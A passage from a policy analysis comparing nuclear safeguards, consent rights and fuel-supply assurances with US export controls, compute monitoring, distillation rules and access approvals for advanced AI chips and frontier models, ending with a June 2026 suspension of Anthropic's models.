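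If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the text of the US-Saudi agreement commits the two governments to "immediately consult" on how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association reads this to mean that Saudi Arabia need not open any other site, and the text sets out no clear way to get access to one.

*What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, includes two different readings of the same text. One contributor finds the core elements of the Additional Protocol in it and is reassured that the IAEA will do the inspecting. The other objects that the IAEA could never reach its "broader conclusion", the formal finding that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, because inspectors could not visit undeclared sites. Special inspections remain available in theory under Saudi Arabia's ordinary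 safeguards agreement.

The objection is more convincing, because Iraq's failure to declare its plants prompted the Protocol. Much depends on whether Saudi Arabia works only with American partners, since sites built with anyone else would fall outside the bilateral agreement. The Arms Control Association cites reports that a confidential side letter lets the kingdom choose foreign companies that offer better terms. As written, the agreement provides the closest inspection at sites built with American partners, which Americans will already know best.

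Other governments may now ask for their own arrangements. The Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) warns that a set of national arrangements would also burden an inspectorate already short of money.

### How well the United States tracked its own exports

A 123 agreement attaches US conditions to particular batches of uranium and plutonium. IAEA inspectors check that all of a country's nuclear material is accounted for, but they do not record which batches carry those conditions, so only the United States and its partner can track those batches.

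In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the American side did so. Its auditors read all 27 cooperation agreements then in force, studied the government's database of nuclear exports since 1950 and its records of security visits, and went to four countries that held American material.

The United States had no current inventory of the nuclear material it had exported. Its database recorded exports, but nobody systematically entered what happened to them afterward, such as whether a reactor had burned the fuel. Most agreements obliged partners to report their holdings on request, but US agencies had rarely asked. The agencies reconciled records every year with only five partners. The reconciliation with Japan produced a 69-page report, while the one with Euratom, then 27 countries, produced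 a single page with one combined total. Australia, a large uranium exporter, showed that fuller accounting was possible by reconciling its accounts with every partner each year and reporting the results to its parliament.

In 1992 Congress ordered an account of American highly enriched uranium abroad. The agencies estimated in January 1993 that 17,500 kilograms remained there, and verified the location of 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 percent. They had 90 days for the work, some partners did not answer in time, and the agencies never finished it afterwards. Officials told GAO that more than 10,000 kilograms of the rest were believed to be in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, under adequate protection, but no one had checked this against an inventory.

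Physical security was harder still to verify, because no agreement gave American officials the right to check how well a partner guarded the material, and they could visit only when the partner agreed. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met international guidelines on 27 of these visits and failed on 21. On the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. The visits aren't a random sample of all sites, since officials gave priority to places with the most dangerous material, though they missed many of those too. The agencies' goal was a visit every five years, but GAO estimated that 21 countries had held bomb-usable quantities without being visited that often.

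Some visits led to new fences and sensors. At one research reactor, the site supervisor told the Americans that security was a matter of national sovereignty. The agencies had the most success when a partner was waiting for an export licence, because they could ask for a visit first. That influence shrank as fewer research reactors needed American highly enriched uranium.

Officials from the Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed with most of GAO's recommendations and called annual reconciliation with every partner unnecessary. Four years later, GAO's next audit identified 11 foreign sites that no US team had visited in over 20 years and that together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015).

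This record matters for proposals to model AI deals on nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's inspections are a serious system with a known gap. The supplier's own tracking, the part an AI exporter could copy most easily, was poor for decades.

### What the provider of hosted access can see

Safeguards are used to check whether a recipient keeps its promises, but the published AI access deals contain no promise about military use or training that an inspector could verify. Suppliers still want to know what recipients do with the technology, and how much they can learn depends on how they supply it.

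With hosted access, every request passes through the supplier's servers, so the supplier has more information than any nuclear inspector. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. It investigated for ten days and closed the accounts, without needing a visa or a host government's consent.

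But a provider that sees requests may not know who sent them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, material they could use to train their own. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, and a defence ministry would be unlikely to accept less. When a ministry buys a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may see few or none of the requests.

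West Germany and Japan raised the same difficulty about trade secrets in nuclear inspections in 1971. It is more serious for AI access deals, because a provider that reads a government's requests learns what its officials are working on, while an inspector at a fuel plant learns how much uranium it holds. The recipient gets no reassurance in return, because only the provider does the checking, and it answers to a different government.

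### Checking exported chips

Once chips leave the United States, the US government relies on the conditions in the export licence. The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to G42's and Humain's approvals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies report or whether American officials may visit. Listed users in the UAE no longer need a licence, so any reporting requirements for them must come from the July 2026 rule or the unpublished framework between the two governments.

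The third-party tests that the US government requires for H200 chips bound for China are much narrower than inspections. They take place in the United States before shipment and check whether the chip is more powerful than the rules allow, but they do not cover how it is used in China.

The Data Center Validated End-User programme, which the Commerce Department created in September 2024, was the closest thing to a nuclear-style arrangement. An operator that passed a review could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each order. In exchange, it had to disclose its customers, describe its physical and computer security, keep records and accept on-site reviews by American officials. A 123 agreement similarly gives a buyer easier access to supply in return for outside scrutiny. The abandoned diffusion rule would have made this kind of approval the main route for large buyers. G42 and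 Humain received individual approvals instead.

For ordinary licences, the department can send an officer to make an end-use check if the host government permits the visit. The officer confirms that the goods arrived, that they are where the buyer said they would be, and that the buyer is using them as the licence allows. Under a rule in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, the department can put the buyer on a list that makes further purchases harder and, after another 60 days, on the export blacklist. American nuclear officials had no such rule for security visits. The department has few people to do these checks. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

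Evidence on smuggling suggests that these checks miss a great deal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The total is very uncertain, but court cases provide firmer evidence about methods. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its members bought the chips through front companies and relabelled them with the name of a fictitious manufacturer.

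If the buyer of record is a shell company that never intended to keep the chips, smuggling them is more like stealing fuel rods than diverting them. An established operator such as G42 has a building, a reputation and future orders to lose. In the Gulf deals, remote use of the chips by customers is probably a greater risk than physical smuggling.

#### Location checks

Chips could be used to verify their own location. In the usual proposal, each chip holds a secret key that only it can use. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 3 milliseconds puts the chip within about 300 kilometres of the server, or 450 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

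If someone moved a chip from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, about 6,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Abu Dhabi would take at least 43 milliseconds by any route. Relaying the message through another computer would only add delay, so a smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. The smuggler's best options are to extract the chip's key or keep the chip off the network. A chip that does not respond may be broken, but a thousand unresponsive chips from one customer would be a good reason for an inspection.

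The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build some form of location check into their chips. Nvidia has resisted mandatory controls in its hardware, though by the end of 2025 it had developed optional software that could show customers where their chips were. Buyers also have objections. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions, which the company denied. A Gulf government might accept location checks more readily as a condition of supply.

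A location check is most useful against chip smuggling. It cannot show what a chip is computing or for whom. If a Chinese company rents a server in Abu Dhabi, the chip stays where it is supposed to be, so the check would not detect the rental.

### Weights in the recipient's hands

If a recipient held a model's weights, inspectors could verify little, because they could not rule out a second copy. Counting works for uranium because a kilogram sent to a secret plant is missing from the declared stock. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inventory check would not reveal the copy.

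The supplier could still ask to check the locks, the access logs and the list of people with passwords. These checks are the digital equivalent of physical security. They help against outside thieves, but they rely on the recipient being honest. A developer can sometimes recognise its model from the answers of a public service that runs it, but this doesn't work if the recipient runs the model privately.

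### What to count

Chips, at least, can be counted individually by serial number, so an inspector could apply the nuclear formula to a data centre without the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant. American rules also have a common unit for chips of different power, called total processing performance. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. The diffusion rule would have allowed most countries 790 million of these units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

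Counting chips measures capacity, whereas nuclear accounting tracks the dangerous product itself. Plutonium made in a reactor stays in the fuel, so inspectors who count the fuel know roughly how much plutonium it contains. A trained model is a file that can leave over a network while every chip stays in place, so even a perfect chip count would not reveal the transfer.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor the computing used to train AI models. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and check that they match the declared runs, repeating parts of the training if necessary.

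Random checks can detect a secret run from a small sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre had worked on the run, and each kept a trace of it, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only one chip in a hundred had worked on it, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a similar probability. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre.

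Shavit's scheme requires knowing where all the chips are and equipping them with the right firmware, which the chips in the Gulf deals are not known to have. A government with a few thousand smuggled chips could train models on them, just as Iraq worked outside its declared plants. The scheme also covers only training, so it would not detect a recipient running a downloaded model for military purposes. Still, it is the best candidate for an AI equivalent of material accounting, and it relies more on engineering than on diplomacy.

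### Who would inspect

No international body has the power to inspect data centres. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models by arrangement with the developers, but have no right to enter a recipient's premises. The American officials who would make end-use checks represent the supplier, as the American inspectors of the 1950s did.

That history can support an argument for starting with supplier inspections. The United States had already made inspections a condition of trade before the IAEA took them over. Fischer writes that India and its allies accepted international safeguards only once it was clear that they could not get American technology without them. Washington could likewise write inspection rights into its chip deals now and transfer them to a neutral body if one is later created.

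Washington handed its inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency because other governments also wanted to know what the inspectors found. Israel and Iran, for example, both have reason to care whether Saudi Arabia is building a nuclear bomb, and neither would be satisfied with an assurance from Saudi Arabia's supplier. In the chip deals, the main concern is whether China is getting access to the computing power. The United States, whose companies sell the chips, most wants to know this and has little need for a neutral inspector. A country worried about its neighbour's military AI would need one, but so far no recipient of the chips has made its neighbours a promise that an inspector could check.

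A neutral inspector would also have to see more than the IAEA does. Weighing a fuel assembly reveals nothing that would help a competitor build one, but repeating part of a training run requires the data, the code and a copy of the weights, which are what the developer is trying to protect. The inspectorate could then become the easiest place to steal them from.

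## Consent rights over later use

A 123 agreement gives the United States consent rights, which let it approve or refuse some later uses or transfers of what it supplied. Inspectors, by contrast, can report what a country has done with its nuclear material but have no say in what it does next.

A consent right differs from the other controls mainly in timing. Officials grant or refuse an export licence before anything leaves the United States. A ban, such as the Emirati promise not to enrich uranium, applies for the whole life of the agreement. Under a consent right, the United States decides only when the recipient asks for permission, perhaps twenty years after delivery, so the same request may fail under one president and succeed under the next.

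### What needs American approval

Under the nine criteria, a recipient needs approval for retransfer, enrichment, reprocessing, and the storage of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The condition on reprocessing also covers any other change in the material's "form or content", which can include cutting open a used fuel rod to study it in a laboratory.

These conditions stay with the material as it changes. Suppose a country buys a tonne of enriched uranium fuel from an American company and burns it in a French-built reactor. The fresh fuel contains no plutonium, but after the usual few years in the reactor it contains about 10 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb. The American conditions apply to all 10 kilograms because the plutonium formed in American fuel, even though no American made or shipped it and the reactor has no American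 parts.

| What the owner wants to do | American approval |
|---|---|
| Keep the used fuel in the reactor's cooling pool | Not normally needed |
| Send the fuel abroad for reprocessing | Needed for the transfer and for the reprocessing |
| Store the separated plutonium | Needed for the storage site |
| Bring the plutonium home or send it to a third country | Needed again for any amount, with extra steps above 500 grams |
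| Turn the plutonium into new reactor fuel | Needed, because the material changes form |

Arrangements involving more than 500 grams of plutonium require extra steps. This threshold is low, since 50 kilograms of used fuel contain that much. The Secretary of Energy must explain the arrangement to the foreign affairs committees and wait 15 days of congressional session. Kerr and Nikitin write that for a transfer of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, the Secretary must also ask the Secretary of Defense whether the guards and containers could stop theft by terrorists. If any of four agencies thinks an arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department must write an assessment like the one that accompanies a new 123 agreement.

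The hardest test concerns warning time. For a plant that had not reprocessed fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a government would need one to three months to make bomb parts from used fuel, but one to three weeks from separated plutonium oxide. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" such warning. This weaker rule favoured the British and French plants already running in 1978 over any that a new partner might build.

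### Case by case or in advance

Japan's electricity companies needed case-by-case US approval for ten years. After the first request in 1978, the two governments concluded a series of similar arrangements. This let the United States see how Japan's programme developed before each decision, but it was risky for the companies, because reprocessing contracts run for many years and a refusal could have left them with fuel they had already paid to reprocess.

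The two governments replaced this system in 1988. Under the revised agreement, the United States gave thirty years' advance consent for Japan to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Shipping the separated plutonium back to Japan by sea required another approval, also for thirty years, which took effect that October. The agreement was controversial in Congress, but Congress did not block it.

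Advance consent depends on a forecast of how the material will be used, and the forecast for Japan was poor. Japan expected to burn its plutonium in reactors, but its prototype breeder reactor failed and most of its power reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011. It now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for about 5,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Under case-by-case consent, American officials could have slowed the approvals as the stock grew. The agreement's first thirty-year term ended in July 2018, and it now continues until either side ends it, so the companies have less certainty than they had in 1988.

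The United States has consented to India reprocessing American material only at particular plants. Their 2008 agreement lets India reprocess American-supplied material, and material produced with it, but only after India builds a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. India also runs a weapons programme outside those safeguards, and a dedicated plant keeps American material away from it. The 2010 arrangement covers two such plants and sets out how American officials may inspect their physical security. A third plant would need a new arrangement and another review by Congress. No American company has sold India a reactor under the agreement, so there has been little material for India to reprocess under this consent.

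Among the AI access deals, the Commerce Department's July 2026 exemption for listed users in the UAE comes closest to advance consent. Listed firms can receive advanced chips, and supply them to one another, without a new licence each time. But the part that covers G42 lasts 270 days, and the department can withdraw the whole exemption without Emirati agreement. G42 can therefore plan little beyond its next orders, whereas Japan's companies could plan a reprocessing programme around their consent.

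### Chips after delivery

American export rules still apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the country. A company in Abu Dhabi needs a re-export licence from the Commerce Department to resell its Nvidia chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. This requirement in effect gives the United States a consent right over retransfer.

US export rules can be stricter for resale than for the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this change covers only exports from the United States, and that applications to re-export the same chips from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Washington could therefore let Nvidia sell an H200 to a Chinese company but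 refuse to let an Emirati firm resell an identical one to the same buyer.

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips under these rules could lawfully rent them in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover computing power supplied over a network. As late as the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) restated in guidance that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence, but left bona fide data-centre operators free to continue their existing work.

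#### The November 2026 rule

The gap narrowed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to Chinese companies or others from arms-embargoed countries. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

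"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A customer with that many would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run. The rule therefore covers companies much too small to train a frontier model from scratch. But 760 H100s could finish a fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations in about four days, so a Chinese customer could still adapt a downloaded model without anyone applying for a licence.

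The rule resembles a nuclear consent right most closely when a data centre's customers change. For example, an operator in Malaysia that buys chips to serve local banks would need a licence if it signed a Chinese customer above the limit two years later, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

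American chips also stay under the rule when a foreign company builds them into its own servers, however small their share of the server. Nuclear agreements are less strict about mixtures, since American rights cover only a proportional share of the plutonium. The stricter treatment is easier to apply to chips because each one remains a separate object inside the server, so nobody has to calculate a share.

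The rule binds exporters, operators and other companies that handle the chips, but their breaches may also have consequences for governments. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A nuclear partner would normally have accepted its duties in a signed agreement and received something in return. Malaysia has no such agreement on chips with the United States, but could lose access to them because of a private company's choice of customer.

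The rule's largest omission is control over the recipient's own activities. Under a Section 123 agreement, the recipient needs American consent to reprocess fuel, even at home, for its own use and with its own staff. None of the published chip rules requires G42 to ask permission before it trains a model for the Emirati armed forces. Chip controls reproduce the consent right over passing technology to others, but they have no equivalent of the rights over enrichment and reprocessing that mattered most to Congress when it passed the 1978 Act.

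#### The abandoned control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have gone further by controlling exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, including some that foreign companies produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A foreign developer might have trained such a model with its own staff and data and still needed American permission to send the weights to some countries. The same reasoning applies to plutonium from a supplied reactor, where the supplier's conditions cover both the equipment and what the recipient makes with it.

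Even this control applied only when weights crossed a border or changed hands. The developer could have used them domestically for any purpose, including military ones. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and deleted the export category for model weights. This removed the closest American equivalent to the treatment of plutonium on the day the new control on renting chips began.

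### Approval of "trusted partners"

The US government has begun to approve individual users of the strongest models. A June 2026 executive order sought access for federal agencies to new frontier models before developers gave them to outside "trusted partners". WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reports that the agencies would have 30 days for a security review, and that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

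Within weeks, developers were treating government approval as a condition of access. OpenAI announced on 26 June that customers would need clearance from the US government before using GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model (Roytburg and Nolan, Fortune, 2026). The company accepted the process as a way to wider release but did not believe it should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE.

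The government's role then spread to the programmes through which developers share restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that the government must now explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which ended only after weeks of negotiation. Anthropic had planned to offer its Mythos model to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

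Britain's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did little to protect its access to their new models in September. The White House asked both companies not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the request was made partly "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, making it available only to a group of American organisations. The memoranda mention work with the institute, but they have no legal force and the US government never signed them. The exclusion was not permanent, and on 1 December the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

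These approvals work more like repeated export licences than like nuclear consent rights. With hosted access, each answer is a new delivery, so a supplier that can disconnect a user at any time hardly needs a separate right over later use of the model. The foreign user also lacks the procedural protection a nuclear partner gets. When Japan asked to move its used fuel, American law named the official who would decide, required a published finding, and set a waiting period. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies were eager to become trusted partners, but nobody outside the administration understood how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

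Officials have reasons for some of this secrecy. Attackers could learn from a published standard which capabilities the government fears, and a model that finds software flaws can do damage within days, before a 15-day notice period ends. But officials could keep the test results secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes, and whether a refused hospital or foreign ministry may ask again.

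### What customers may do with the answers

Once a customer has a model's answers, the provider has to rely on its contract to control their use. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on the answers and restrict passing on access to others. Either company can waive these terms, so in effect each holds a private consent right.

An AI company uses its consent right over later use to protect its business, which leaves gaps. A start-up that trains a rival customer-service assistant on the model's answers breaks the rule against competing models, but a defence ministry that uses them to train a small model to sort drone footage may not, because it doesn't compete with the company. Other clauses may forbid particular weapons uses, but the company also decides whether to enforce those, and it may not want to lose a government customer.

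#### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a large set of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Its model usually remains weaker overall, but it can improve a great deal in the areas the questions cover, because it learns from finished solutions that took a lot of work to discover.

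Little data or computing power is involved. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 had collected more than 16 million exchanges. If each exchange ran to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words, about four characters long), the collection would total 16 billion tokens, or 64 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. Training a model with 100 billion weights on all of it once takes about 10^22 operations. A hundred H100s could do that in three days, far below any threshold in the chip rules.

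Suppose a ministry in a recipient country buys hosted access to a frontier model. A national AI company obtains ten million answers through the ministry's account, trains a new model on them, and gives the new model to the army. The army later shares its weights with a neighbouring state.

The developer can close the ministry's account and sue it for breach of contract. Courts in many countries let a private company sue a foreign state over a commercial contract, though seizing state property to collect the money is much harder. The developer's claim against the AI company is weaker, because that company may never have accepted the terms, and it has no contract claim against the army or the neighbour. The developer has no obvious property right in the new model either. The new model's weights are not a copy of the developer's, and American copyright law does not protect text that a machine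 wrote without a human author.

The US government would have no direct claim either. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it has not received an export. The November 2026 rule narrows that principle for rented chips but does not control models trained on another model's answers. Washington could still blacklist the AI company, refuse it chips, or press the developer to drop the ministry. Those steps would make future supply harder to get, but the army would keep the model it already has.

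With plutonium, all four parties would face American conditions. The recipient's government would have made promises covering anyone under its authority who held the material. Sending it to the neighbour would require American consent, and the neighbour would normally have to accept similar conditions first. These duties would continue even if the agreement ended. In the AI example, by contrast, the ministry has promised something only as a customer, and the rest of its government has promised nothing. The published memoranda with Britain and Australia would not change this, because they contain no commitment about training on answers.

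#### Proving where a model came from

A government could accept such a commitment, but the supplier would still have to prove a breach. Plutonium is easier to trace than a distilled model, which has no delivery record, because a country that buys fuel from abroad knows which shipment each fuel assembly came from. A distilled model may reproduce the stronger model's style, or even its name when asked what it is, but so may a model trained on public web pages, which now contain much AI-written text.

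Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's answers, could supply better evidence that another model was trained on those answers. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model, even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. They called this effect "radioactivity". But the provider would have to watermark its answers beforehand, and a careful distiller could have another model rewrite them before training.

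Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem proving that a recipient had used their know-how. An engineer who has worked in a supplied enrichment plant can help build another without importing any parts. The ninth criterion of Section 123 extends all the other conditions to plants that a recipient builds with sensitive American technology, but somebody must show that the recipient used that technology. Under guidelines published in 1978 by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, a buyer of an enrichment or reprocessing plant had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed number of years. The supplier did not have to prove copying.

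An AI version of the nuclear presumption might cover any model above a certain ability that a recipient country trains within two years of receiving access, and treat it as derived from the supplied model. That would remove the need for watermarks. It would also require developers who had never used the American model, such as a university group, to get American approval before sharing their own work abroad. The nuclear presumption affected a few buyers of one rare kind of plant, while the AI presumption would affect every country with a subscription and a capable research group.

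A narrower promise seems more practical. The recipient government could agree to make unauthorised distillation an offence, investigate developers' complaints, and require any company found responsible to seek consent before passing the model on. The developer would still have to produce evidence, but it could take that evidence to a public authority, which, unlike a foreign company, would have the power to question staff and seize computers.

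## Assurances that supply will continue

A supply assurance protects the recipient, unlike most conditions in a 123 agreement, which protect the supplier. It is a promise that supply will continue, with some means of keeping it, such as a stock of fuel or another country that has agreed to provide fuel instead.

A 123 agreement is a weaker assurance than a promise to supply, because it allows American firms to sell but does not require them to. A commercial contract obliges the seller to deliver, but it usually excuses a seller whose government forbids delivery, and a buyer who wins damages still lacks the fuel. A long-term agreement doesn't guarantee supply either. In 2018 the United States limited the licensing of nuclear exports to China while their 123 agreement was still in force.

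### The promise to Tarapur

General Electric built the two reactors at Tarapur, India's first nuclear power station, and an American government loan paid for much of the work. Commercial operation began in 1969. The reactors burn low-enriched uranium, which India could not make. The United States therefore promised, in an August 1963 agreement, to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for thirty years. India agreed to use no other nuclear fuel there except material recovered from the American fuel.

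This went further than most 123 agreements, because the US government had promised to sell. It also tied India to a single supplier.

India's 1974 nuclear test did not use material from Tarapur, which was under safeguards. But India refused to accept the comprehensive safeguards that the 1978 Act required. After a grace period of about two years for existing customers, the Act barred the United States from licensing fuel for Tarapur without a presidential exception.

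The first test came within weeks, in April 1978, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split two to two over a shipment of 7.6 tonnes. President Carter authorised the shipment by executive order, and the House of Representatives voted 227 to 181 against overturning his decision.

The harder case came after the grace period, when the Commission unanimously refused two applications covering about 38 tons of fuel in May 1980. Carter overrode it again in June, worried that India would consider itself free of the safeguards at Tarapur if the United States broke its side of the 1963 agreement. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipments, but both chambers had to agree, and the Senate resolution failed 46 to 48. If two senators had changed sides, Congress would have stopped fuel that the United States had promised seventeen years earlier.

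No president could count on winning that vote every time. In July 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi announced that France would replace the United States as the fuel supplier, under the safeguards of the 1963 agreement. France supplied the fuel until the agreement expired in October 1993. By then France also required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, so India turned to China in the mid-1990s and to Russia in 2001.

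The American promise failed, but Tarapur kept running and India avoided the blackout it had feared. This was possible because another country could make the same fuel and Washington wanted it to do so.

### Fuel clauses, reserves and the bank in Kazakhstan

Indian negotiators had Tarapur in mind when they worked on the 2008 agreement. In Article 5, the United States committed to helping India gain access to fuel from firms in several countries. It would also support India in building a "strategic reserve" large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of its reactors. If supply still broke down, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore it.

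These clauses rely on other suppliers because India no longer wanted to depend on an American promise alone. But when President Bush sent the agreement to Congress, he described the fuel assurances as political commitments that were not legally binding. The 2006 Hyde Act had also said that any fuel reserve should match the reactors' reasonable operating needs, and that if the United States ended its own nuclear trade with India under American law, it should try to stop other suppliers from taking its place. India could therefore see the Hyde Act as contradicting the agreement's promise to find it new suppliers.

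India's practical gain came from access to the uranium market. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. India has since bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and others, so American officials can no longer cut off its supply by themselves.

Other countries can turn to shared fuel reserves, which governments set up partly to weaken the argument for national enrichment plants. A country that is confident it can buy fuel has less reason to make its own.

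| Reserve | Approximate size | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| American Assured Fuel Supply, available since 2011 | 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | US Department of Energy |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, since 2010 | 120 tonnes | Russia supplies the fuel at the request of the IAEA's director general |
| IAEA bank at Oskemen, Kazakhstan, stocked in 2019 | 90 tonnes | IAEA's director general |

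The Energy Department made the American reserve by diluting highly enriched uranium from the weapons programme. The department sells the fuel at market prices, and only to buyers that face a supply disruption and cannot get fuel commercially. A foreign buyer's country must have a 123 agreement with the United States. The reserve can help if a commercial supplier fails, but it offers little protection against a US government decision to cut off supply, because the government controls the reserve.

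The IAEA bank addresses that weakness. It cost about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett. Most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait and Norway. The uranium is stored at a Kazakh metal plant and belongs to the IAEA.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or through another government. It must have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, so India would not qualify. There must also be no finding of diversion and no safeguards problem before the IAEA's board. The country pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the bank.

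The bank holds enough uranium for one full core of a large reactor, or about three ordinary refuellings. No country is known to have drawn on it or on the American reserve. This may be because they deter political cutoffs, or because the market already works well enough. They could protect a country with one or two reactors, but a country with twenty would need its own stock.

### The June 2026 suspension

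None of the published AI access deals contains an American promise of continued supply. The first large interruption, in June 2026, affected both countries that had signed memoranda with American developers and countries that had not.

#### From offer to cutoff

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended Project Glasswing to more organisations and countries on 2 June. The new partners could use Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

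Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* dates Europe's access to Mythos 5 from that day and names ENISA and NATO among the recipients. This is probably wrong. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week later, and an ENISA official confirmed at the time that the agency had no active access, as Digital Watch reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. According to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on how Europe would use the model securely.

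On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check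 users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

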